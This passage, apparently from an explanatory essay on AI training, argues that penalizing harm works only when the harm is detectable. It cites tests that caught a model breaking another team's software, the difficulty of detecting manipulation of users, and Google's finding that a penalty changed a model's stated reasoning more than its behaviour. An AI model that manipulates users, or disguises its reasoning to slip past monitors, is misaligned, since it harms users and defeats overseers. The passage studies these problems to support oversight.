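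Penalizing the harm itself avoids this problem only if somebody can detect the harm. Choudhury and colleagues could detect it because they had written tests for the absent team's software and knew in advance which changes would break it. No comparable test exists for manipulation of a user, so designers are likely to rely on indirect signs, such as complaints, suspicious phrases or a judge's opinion. They then need a second measure of harm that is not used in training. Google could tell that its penalty had changed the reasoning more than the behaviour because it also examined the solutions.
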